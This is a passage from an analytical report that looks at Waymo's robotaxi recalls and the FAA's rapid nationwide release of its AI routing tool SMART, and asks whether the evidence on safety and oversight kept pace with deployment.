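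The latest federal data may be less favourable. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, claims that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its mileage. Motorhead is a blog highly critical of Tesla, so this is a reason to look further rather than an established finding. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found Tesla's reports of three more fatal crashes in redacted federal records. Those cars were using driver assistance with a human responsible for driving, so the crashes don't belong in a robotaxi's crash rate.

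Other companies' records are also hard to interpret. Cruise had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data and Waymo had 64, but without Cruise's mileage, these counts don't show which fleet was safer. Waymo's results don't show how safe its competitors are either, because they use different software, sensors and rules for when a person steps in. IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, and whether anyone was supervising. This would take the companies little effort, since they already know how far their cars drive.

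### Does waiting cost lives?

After the IIHS study, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complained in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills many people every year. Kalra and Groves made this argument more formally in 2017, using their RAND model to compare releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. They found that early release could prevent more harm.

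As a simplified example, suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region and that driverless cars could replace all of them. Today's driverless cars would be 10% safer than human drivers, and after five years of development they would be 80% safer. Releasing them now instead of waiting five years would save ten lives a year, or 50 in total. After that, the two plans would give the same result.

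The example assumes we know the cars are 10% safer. If they are 10% more dangerous, early release causes 50 deaths instead of preventing 50. Showing even a 20% reduction in deaths takes billions of miles of driving, so a company can't tell from road data alone whether its cars are safer or more dangerous when it releases them. The argument for early release is therefore stronger for Waymo in Phoenix, where its cars already have a long record of fewer injuries, than for a new competitor in its first week there.

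Early release can also slow progress if it goes badly. Teoh and colleagues note that a single crash ended Uber's programme, after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that another ended Cruise's, after the dragging in 2023. People who believe that driverless cars will save many lives have a strong reason to avoid a third case. A modest delay also does limited harm at first, because a new fleet is small. Waymo's cars have avoided an estimated 55 serious crashes in total so far.

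Even this estimate assumes that the taxis replace human driving. They add miles when they carry passengers who would otherwise have taken the train, or when they drive empty to the next pickup. Since Waymo's cars have about 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, the service reduces injury crashes overall only if more than about 18% of its miles replace human driving. The share is probably well above that, because many customers would otherwise have used a human-driven taxi or their own car, but this can't be confirmed from crash records.

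## What Waymo's recalls show about faults found after release

Recalls can reveal dangerous mistakes that don't show up in crash totals. A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that vehicles have a safety defect. The manufacturer must describe the fault and the remedy, and list what it learned and when. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so a recall doesn't have to take any of them off the road, and the company has sometimes finished the repair before filing the notice. The dates and causes in these notices are Waymo's own account.

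### School buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a driverless Waymo going around one. The car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side of the bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) confirms that the agency opened its inquiry because of this report. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

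Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour with the old predictions, so an engineer who tested the feature and the prediction software separately could have missed the fault.

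The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company released a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and every car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event.

The fleet drove roughly 18 million miles with the fault. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, or about one every 1.5 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have needed about 4.5 million miles of ordinary driving to have a 95% chance of seeing one such case before release. The true rate was higher because some events drew no citation, but a fault this rare can still get through a long road test and then appear repeatedly within weeks of release. Staged encounters with school buses could have found it much sooner if they reproduced the circumstances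 in which the software treated the car as being in the way.

By 20 November, cameras on Austin's school buses had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo's cars. The school district asked the company to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. Topka (2025), head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so and whether it would file a recall. The district said Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and by 1 December the company had received its 20th citation in Austin. The next day Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Austin alone had recorded eight more citations than Waymo attributed to the fault, so some of the violations probably had other causes.

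In one incident after the update, a remote worker's mistake led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus in Austin. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Because the car had stopped correctly and drove on after the worker's wrong answer, improving the driving software alone would not prevent a repeat.

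On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

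Most incidents came after the update, but that doesn't prove it failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine school weeks. The year after the update had about 36, and the fleet was soon driving twice as many miles a week. If the update had changed nothing, there should have been roughly eight incidents after it for every one before, so a narrow majority would suggest a large improvement. But if nearly all the later incidents happened before March, they fell within about 12 school weeks. In that case, there would have been only two or three later incidents for each earlier one even if the update did nothing, so a majority could mean that it achieved very little.

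NHTSA has not published the monthly counts that would settle this. In December 2025 it asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. More than seven months without a citation is encouraging, although that period includes the summer holiday. Some violations may also have gone uncited, since the first event Waymo found did not lead to a citation.

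### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places this in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images would not have helped, because the car had already detected the danger and the fault was in its response.

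That day Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive. Four days later it decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles, a quick response to one incident with nobody aboard. The restrictions reduced the cars' exposure to floods but did not fix how a car would respond to one, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May. That month Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

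### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides on 12 November 2025, at first to some riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported. The first known failures at closed lanes came five months later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one on 11 April and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures.

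On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone that month with police in pursuit, told CBS News he had said to his fiancée that they were going to die in the car.

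Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day and recalled 3,871 of them in June. New software made the cars better at recognising roadworks, gave closures higher priority and slowed a car when it might be in one. The company began installing the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

More entries followed in the autumn, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) highlighted two incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous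 vehicles from state freeways*).

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too. On 19 November it filed a recall of its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, with no remedy yet except to keep them off freeways.

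The autumn incidents in the recall documents begin no earlier than 1 October, 14 weeks after Waymo returned to freeways. The June update would therefore have looked like a success in late September, but 14 weeks without an incident was weak evidence that it had worked. The 13 entries in spring had happened on only three days, because every car runs the same software and a closure that one car mishandles is likely to cause the same error in the next. Three such days in the 27 weeks since public service began is an average of one every nine weeks. If they occur at random, there was about a one in five chance of going 14 weeks without one even if the update had changed nothing. That chance would have fallen to 5% only after 27 weeks without one, at the end of December.

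This calculation is rough because the amount of freeway driving changed and Waymo may not have known of every entry. The company could also learn faster from simulation or a test track, if the tests included closures unlike those in April and May.

### A police officer hidden from view

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, for cars that misinterpreted police officers directing traffic. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the motoring website AutoSpies, describes the crash behind it. On 8 May 2026 an officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

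A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA in May, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), appears to describe the same collision. It happened in Austin at 8 mph and injured nobody. According to the report, officers were directing traffic, and the Waymo stopped and then proceeded "after cross traffic cleared". The report doesn't mention that an officer had told the Waymo to stop. The important fact was that the car acted as if this instruction no longer applied once the officer was out of sight, but readers of the report could have taken the collision for an ordinary misunderstanding at a junction.

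Waymo started sending out an update in mid-September, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the rollout finished on 6 November. The fleet drove more than 70 million miles between the crash and the first car's update.

| Fault | First known event | When every car had an update | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
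| Driving past school buses | 22 September 2025 | 56 days later | More violations; NHTSA is investigating whether the update worked |
| Driving into floodwater | 20 April 2026 | Restrictions the same day; final remedy still in development in May | More cars entered flooded streets in May |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 11 April 2026 | 79 days later | Eleven more incidents from 1 October |
| Ignoring an officer who is out of sight | 8 May 2026 | 182 days later | Too early to tell |

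Because its cars share software, Waymo can install a finished correction across thousands of them within two weeks, which no fleet of human drivers could match. Most of the delay comes earlier, while engineers look for the cause and decide what to change. Shared software also spreads a fault to every car at once, as the August 2025 release did.

### A crash that may not be a fault

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from between two vehicles. The Waymo was doing 17 mph where the limit was 25, just beyond a 15 mph zone. It braked before hitting her, and she walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

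In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars around. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about a third of the distance to stop from 10 mph that it needs from 17 mph. The software may have met its designers' requirements and still driven too fast for that street. A search for programming errors would not settle that question, which is one for validation. NHTSA and the NTSB are still investigating, so the crash is not yet evidence of a defect.

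### Other companies' repairs

The best-known failure at another driverless-car company was a Cruise car's crash with a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this response. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Under the 3/p rule, Cruise would have needed 30 million to 300 million miles of ordinary driving to show that the change had reduced that rate, and it had driven only a few million without a human driver.

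California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision the day it happened. Recalls depend on this kind of openness, because outsiders can't ask whether a company has fixed the cause of an incident they don't know about.

Software repairs also fail in cars with human drivers. NHTSA is also investigating a repair by Ford, which in 2024 recalled Maverick pickup trucks whose rear-view cameras could freeze and show the driver an old picture. Five owners have complained that the camera still froze after a dealer updated the software. Deciding when to move off from behind a school bus is much harder than keeping a camera picture live, so some of Waymo's first attempts at a repair can be expected to fail too.

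There is little comparable evidence from Waymo's current competitors. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), but an investigation that starts so early reflects the regulator's concern more than the car's record.

### A safety loop or a test on the public?

Waymo described its November recalls to Engadget as "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology as it expands into more complex environments. Several facts support this view. Any learned system needs some checking after release, and Waymo's monitoring found the first school-bus event without a complaint. Its response to the San Antonio flood took less than a day. The events in these recalls caused one known collision and no known injuries, and Waymo's fleet has far fewer injury crashes per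 mile than human drivers do. Human drivers also pass school buses, as five did in Austin on 12 January, and correcting one driver doesn't correct the others.

Koopman is harsher in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall. He says Waymo made quick fixes to three problems, kept driving, and saw more incidents each time. He also objects that the recalls came only after prominent news stories. That objection fits the school-bus and closed-lane recalls better than the flood recall, which Waymo decided on within four days of the only event in its filing. The autumn freeway incidents have since strengthened his main point, because they followed a full software update and not just a temporary restriction.

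Koopman doubts that a company can reliably keep its cars away from a hazard by tracking where it is. The April measures at Phoenix show why, because better information about planned closures works only if it is complete or the car responds correctly to the cones at any closure it omits. Taking every car off the freeway is more reliable because Waymo doesn't need to know where the closures are, but it costs the company much more.

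The people most exposed to these faults were children at bus stops and workers behind cones, who had not chosen to ride in a driverless car. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the Austin school district complained that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads for a few hours each school day until the company could show that the update worked. Waymo refused, and so in effect tested the correction around the same children.

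Both accounts are partly right. Waymo does find and repair faults, but with school buses and freeways it relied on its first repairs before it had strong evidence that they worked. It could get that evidence sooner by counting how many stopped school buses or closed lanes its cars had encountered since an update, and how many they had handled correctly, than by waiting for incidents. If the cars passed 300 varied lane closures without entering one, that would support a failure rate below one in 100, even if it took only a few weeks. Waymo could gather these counts with a person at the wheel, as it now plans to do on freeways, and publish them before the cars drive there alone again.

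## The FAA's release of an AI routing tool before its trial period had ended

Mistakes by SMART, the FAA's routing tool, are harder to notice than a driverless taxi entering a closed lane, because staff review each suggestion before any aircraft follows it and controllers handle the resulting traffic. Outsiders therefore depend on what the FAA measures and publishes, and by early December 2026 it had published very little.

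### Separating aircraft and managing traffic flow

Air-traffic control combines two jobs that work on different timescales. One is keeping every pair of aircraft a safe distance apart. At American airliners' cruising altitudes, the usual minimum is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two jets approaching head-on at 450 knots each close a five-mile gap in 20 seconds, so controllers do this job minute by minute.

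Traffic managers work hours ahead and look at numbers of aircraft rather than pairs. Each controller or small team handles a block of airspace called a sector, and can manage only so many aircraft at once. If a sector can take 15 aircraft in a quarter of an hour and airline schedules would put 20 in it at six o'clock, a traffic manager can delay five departures or send those flights around the sector. Early warning makes delays cheaper, because an aircraft waiting at the gate burns hardly any fuel.

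The FAA and its supplier rely on this division when they defend SMART, which helps manage traffic flow but has no direct part in keeping aircraft apart. But the two jobs are connected. If a traffic manager expects 15 aircraft and 20 turn up, nobody is in immediate danger, but the controller has a third more aircraft to keep apart than expected. FedScoop described SMART at its launch as a tool for cutting delays and cancellations, not for improving safety. The FAA fact sheet, however, says that controllers keep aircraft safely separated and that SMART helps them do it. If it does, inaccurate predictions from SMART can also make that work harder.

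### How a suggestion reaches a flight

SMART is one part of Flow Management Data and Services, a larger system that will replace the software FAA traffic managers use now. In *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract, the FAA said that staff often need many screens and spreadsheets to find the data for a decision. SMART bases its predictions and suggestions on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty.

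Suppose the software predicts at noon that storms will block the usual route from Atlanta to Washington at four o'clock, and suggests sending 12 flights farther east. Specialists at a SMART operations centre, which Davis says works around the clock, review the suggestion first. If they approve it, it goes through the national command centre to local managers, who accept or refuse it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) reports that airlines also have a choice. Their dispatchers, who plan flights with the pilots, would handle any proposed change. The crews then fly the new route, and controllers keep the planes apart from other traffic as usual.

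Phillip Buckendorf, the head of SMART's developer, Air Space Intelligence, compares the tool to a chess aid that lets traffic managers see four or five moves ahead. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* he says that "the machine never makes a decision". That accurately describes the procedure, but reviewers with automation bias may still approve a bad suggestion.

### From contract to national use

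The FAA awarded the contract on 22 June 2026. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) gives its value as $875 million over 12 years. Six days before the award, a senior FAA adviser had said the agency still needed to define key functions, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). Planners were using the tool 91 days after the award.

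The release was less hasty than it looks, because three companies had already built rival prototypes and Air Space Intelligence had been supplying similar software to airlines since 2021. But if the tool's functions were still undefined in mid-June, nobody can have tested them in their final form for much more than three months.

| Date in 2026 | Day of the trial | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | – | The FAA awards the contract |
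| 21 September | 0 | Use begins around Washington |
| 9 October | 18 | Lawmakers ask the FAA to pause the tool |
| 13 October | 22 | House Democrats ask for an audit |
| During October | 10–40 | Use spreads to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions |
| 10 November | 50 | The FAA extends the tool to all 22 en-route centres |
| 24 November | 64 | House Democrats ask for the evidence behind the expansion |
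| 1 December | 71 | The FAA administrator appears before a House subcommittee |
| 20 December | 90 | Planned end of the trial |

Lawmakers had understood that the 90-day trial would end before the tool was used nationally. In August, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA would complete the rollout in stages by spring 2027, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026). At the launch he told reporters "we slow roll this" and doubted that travellers would notice a difference by Christmas. But the tool was in use in three more regions within six weeks and across the country within eight.

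FAA administrator Bryan Bedford explained the expansion at the December hearing, saying that people in the industry had asked to test SMART on routes outside the capital region and that the FAA was still validating it with airlines, according to MeriTalk. By this account, the FAA made the trial bigger rather than ending it early. There is some sense in that, because storms and traffic around Denver differ from those around Washington, and a trial confined to Washington can't show how well the tool works around Denver.

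A bigger trial still needs a standard for when to stop it. Representative Hank Johnson asked Bedford which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project and that SMART was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmark. A safety officer can object to a bad decision, but outsiders can't tell from the officer's presence what the tool had to achieve by day 50 or whether it did.

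### What the FAA knew before the launch

Officials have publicly given only one figure for the tool's accuracy, and it dates from before the contract. In May, Bedford said that three companies had each built a digital twin, a detailed computer model of American airspace and its traffic. He said all three represented "how the airspace actually works at about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026).

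He didn't explain what was right 96% of the time. It could mean that the models' traffic counts were off by 4% on average, which would be impressive several hours ahead. It could also mean that they correctly predicted whether a sector would be overloaded 96% of the time. That would be much less impressive, because if sectors are overloaded 4% of the time, a model that never predicts an overload is also right 96% of the time. The figure isn't specific to SMART either, since it covers two models that the FAA didn't choose.

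Davis reports that, according to officials, SMART also went through phased operational testing, staff training and assessments before it spread beyond Washington. That may well be true, but they haven't released the results. The October letter to Duffy and Bedford (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) requested specific documents. It asked whether the FAA had completed and signed the safety risk document that its own management system uses, who had approved the tool for operational use, and whether anyone had waived or shortened a review to meet the September date. It also asked how the tool had performed in severe weather, with poor data and during outages. If the FAA did these tests and reviews, it could answer the questions from existing documents.

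The letter's deadline was 19 October. In its 10 November announcement, the FAA did not answer the letter's questions about testing and training, as AVweb pointed out. House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, with a deadline of 30 November, the day before the hearing. The FAA declined to comment and said it would reply to them directly, according to CNA. It may have done so privately, but no safety assessment had been made public by that deadline.

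An audit would give an independent answer. In October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART and the larger system around it. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* lists what they want checked, including the safety risk assessments, how the FAA plans to test and certify the systems, and whether it has set measurable standards for safety and reliability. But audits are slow. The GAO's audit of interference with aviation's radio signals, published the day SMART launched, took from April 2025 to September 2026. An audit of SMART that took as long would end in spring 2028.

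### What 180 rerouted flights can show

In the one result the FAA has published, SMART helped planners reroute 180 flights between 21 September and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, with total savings of 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons. Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, later told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the number of rerouted flights had passed 200 and that one had saved an hour.

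These numbers are too small to show that bad advice is rare. Even if none of the 180 reroutes turned out badly, which the FAA hasn't claimed, the rate of bad advice could still be as high as 1.7% by the 3/p rule. If the national rollout eventually produced 500 reroutes a day, about eight of them would be bad at that rate. Most of these would waste time and fuel rather than endanger anyone, but the FAA still needs more evidence.

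Even 1.7% is too optimistic, because the rule assumes that the cases are independent. Delta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that 29 of its flights accepted SMART's reroutes around weather in Atlanta on 4 November. If the FAA's total includes them, about a sixth of its evidence comes from one airline in one place on one day. A forecast that was right for the first of those flights was probably right for the other 28. If the 180 flights came from only 20 separate spells of bad weather, the limit would be closer to 15%.

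The 10-minute saving is also hard to interpret because, as Infobae notes, the FAA explained neither how it calculated the savings nor what it compared them with. For example, a storm might seem likely to block a direct route, and SMART might find a five-minute detour where planners would normally choose a 15-minute one. If the storm then died out before the aircraft arrived, leaving the direct route open, the FAA could in good faith report either a 10-minute saving over the usual detour or a five-minute loss compared with the direct route.

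An average for the rerouted flights also leaves out the effect on other flights. Moving 12 flights out of one sector puts them in another, where they may delay flights that SMART did not reroute. The FAA could have used its staged release to detect this, by switching the tool on at a few centres at a time, in random order, and comparing delays at centres with and without it in the same weeks. That comparison was no longer possible after 10 November, when the last centres received SMART.

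Predictions of congestion are easier to check than savings, but harder to check than weather forecasts. If SMART predicts 20 aircraft in a sector that can take 15, and planners move five of them, only 15 arrive, and the prediction looks wrong because people acted on it. To score such predictions fairly, the FAA would have to run SMART on old traffic data or collect predictions that nobody used. Bedford told the subcommittee about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather data showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find a way around the storm. The FAA could test that by running the software on the data available that morning.

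### Lawmakers, controllers and airlines

Some of the critics' arguments against the release are weak. The October letter opens with the January 2025 collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Reagan National, which killed 67 people. The aircraft collided a few hundred feet above the Potomac. In June the FAA planned to use SMART only for traffic at 24,000 feet and above, so a tool kept to that limit would have played no part in such an accident.

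The November letter also mentions the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, three days after the expansion, when a telecommunications failure halted departures for nearly five hours. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor and says the tool doesn't feed information directly into the air-traffic control system, AVweb reports. The timing isn't evidence that SMART contributed, since the FAA's network had also failed on the day SMART launched, because a construction crew in New Jersey had cut a cable.

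Their complaint about staff is better supported. The October letter cited several unnamed sources who said safety workers had heard about the launch only days in advance or not at all. Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, said on launch day that controllers had not been involved in the design or received training, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. FedScoop reported that a conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries, but he still signed the letter and asked for independently verified tests.

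The controllers' union has been more careful than the politicians who cite it. In WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, the union says it took no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and so "cannot speak to its effect" on controllers. That isn't a claim that the tool is unsafe. Buckendorf's reply that SMART is for traffic managers, not controllers, doesn't fully answer the union, because controllers have to handle the traffic that the plans produce. They are likely to be the first to notice if a sector keeps filling up when the software predicted it would be quiet. The November letter also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. Nobody has proved this in public, but if staff believed it, they would report fewer problems during the trial.

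Airlines mostly praise the tool in public. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said it could significantly reduce delays and cancellations in bad weather, and Delta's chief executive said his company was helping to develop it, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. Privately, airlines were less sure, and days before the launch they still couldn't find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool panicked* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico.

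Dave Riley, who spent more than 20 years as an FAA controller, calls SMART "a step in the right direction". He doesn't expect it to endanger passengers or to solve the system's largest problem, the FAA's shortage of thousands of controllers.

### How advice could still do harm

In May, a participant said the project wasn't focused on "safety critical functions" (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*). A single bad suggestion is unlikely to hurt anyone. The risks come from many suggestions being wrong at once, from the work they create and from people coming to depend on them.

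Suppose 30 flights have to get past a line of storms. If 30 dispatchers judge the gaps separately, and each has a 10% chance of choosing badly, three flights on average will end up in the wrong place, and almost never more than eight. If they all follow one forecast that has a 5% chance of being wrong, the average falls to one and a half flights, but one storm in 20 puts all 30 in the wrong place at once, and controllers have to turn them around in crowded airspace. Real dispatchers share weather data, so their errors already overlap somewhat, but a single national tool would increase the overlap.

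The company that makes SMART also makes Flyways, which dispatchers at Delta, United and Alaska Airlines use to plan routes. If the two products share weather inputs or prediction methods, a dispatcher who checks SMART's suggestion against Flyways may be consulting nearly the same forecast twice, which could weaken the check. How much they share isn't public.

Guy praised the tool in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, saying that better weather information now lets the FAA fly in many cases where, under the older system, "we could not fly". This saves passengers time when the information is right, but if it is wrong, aircraft head towards a storm that the older system would have kept them away from. That is the kind of error that would matter most. Pilots have weather radar and will fly around the storm, but they will then all need new paths from controllers at the same time.

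Every suggestion also takes time to review. A change before departure makes work for specialists, local managers and dispatchers, and a change in flight adds work for the controller and the crew. The extra work may be worthwhile if it prevents a larger problem later. The FAA's trial could test this by comparing controllers' workload on similar days with and without SMART's changes, but the agency hasn't said whether the trial does so.

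Dependence would take longer to develop. Planners can currently ignore SMART and work as they did in August. That will be harder once the FAA has retired the old flow-management software and new staff have learned the job using SMART's predictions. Airline schedules may also come to depend on the tool. Airlines pad their timetables to absorb delays, and Bedford has suggested that better planning could remove the padding and save about $1 billion a month. The FAA also promises room for additional airlines and cargo flights in its fact sheet. Both changes would use up slack that now protects the system from disruptions. An outage in 2030 could therefore do more damage than one in 2026, and a trial held before the slack is gone can't measure how much more.

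### Flyways and trials in Europe

The best reason to expect SMART to work is that airlines have used Flyways for five years. Rose (2026) reports in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* that Alaska Airlines, which operates about 1,500 flights a day, began using it in 2021. The software suggests routes, and a dispatcher picks one. Dispatchers were sceptical at first, but an Alaska manager says they quickly accepted it because they saw results almost at once. They had an advantage over the FAA's staff, because Air Space Intelligence developed the product in close cooperation with the airline that would use it.

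Alaska says Flyways saves tens of thousands of hours in the air and about a million gallons of fuel a year. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at the FAA's rate of 80 gallons per 10 minutes, even 10,000 hours should save nearly five million gallons. Perhaps the hours cover several years, but Alaska, like the FAA, needs to explain how it got its figures. A million gallons a year averages less than two gallons per flight, so most flights probably save little or no fuel.

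Success at one airline might not carry over to the whole country. Alaska can save time by finding an uncrowded route that other airlines don't know about, but that route would fill up if a national tool recommended it to every airline. Navigation apps cause the same problem when they send every driver down the same side street. SMART is supposed to prevent this by planning all flights together, which is a harder task than the one Flyways has been doing since 2021.

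The European project MUFASA is a better model for testing the reviewers. In it, Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014) had 16 controllers resolve conflicts between simulated aircraft. The controllers later saw the same conflicts in disguised form, with suggested solutions that appeared to come from software. Some suggestions were the controller's own earlier solutions, and others were a colleague's different but equally safe ones. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, but still rejected about a quarter of them.

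Delta says FAA facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations from SMART, the only acceptance rate available for the tool. It is good that managers there don't approve everything. But the controllers in MUFASA refused plenty of safe advice, so eight refusals don't show that Atlanta's managers caught eight mistakes. They could have refused eight good suggestions and accepted a few bad ones. To find out, someone who doesn't know which suggestions the managers accepted would have to judge all 58. MUFASA tested advice on keeping aircraft apart rather than managing traffic flow, and its advice didn't come from machine learning, but those differences probably don't much affect why people refuse suggestions.

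A British trial shows how to collect evidence before anyone relies on a tool. When low cloud hides Heathrow's runways from the control tower, controllers leave bigger gaps between landings. In 2019 NATS, Britain's main air-traffic control company, began testing software that used camera images to judge when an aircraft had left the runway. Controllers didn't act on its output during the trial. NATS planned to study more than 50,000 arrivals before taking its findings to the regulator. If the software made no mistakes in 50,000 arrivals, the 3/p rule would put its error rate below about one in 17,000.

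The FAA could do something similar without taking SMART away from anyone. Specialists could approve suggestions as they do now, then withhold a random half and compare how the two groups of flights fare. If delays typically vary by about 20 minutes from flight to flight, 63 flights in each group, or 126 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-minute reduction. The FAA would need more than that because flights in the same storm tend to have similar delays, but it had already rerouted 180 flights by the day it released the tool nationwide.

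## Whether rules, standards and inspectors have kept up with deployment

SMART reached every en-route centre in the country 50 days after its launch. Driverless taxis have been spreading for longer, but more slowly, and Waymo publishes the mileage needed to measure how fast they are spreading.

| By the end of | Waymo's total rider-only miles | Doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
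| October 2023 | 7.1 million | – |
| January 2025 | 56.7 million | 5 months |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 7 months |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 8 months |

Over the 32 months, the total doubled about every six months. Percentage growth is slowing, but the cars averaged 16 million miles a month over the last nine months, nearly five times the monthly average for the 15 months to January 2025.

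CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles. The agency expects between 700,000 and three million by 2035. Even reaching three million would mean doubling about every 14 months, a slower rate than in 2025.

At the start of 2025, ECMWF and NOAA had no machine-learning weather forecasting systems in official operation. By the end of the year they had five between them, counting NOAA's hybrid. Aircraft are the exception, with no clear case yet of a certified machine-learning component on board.

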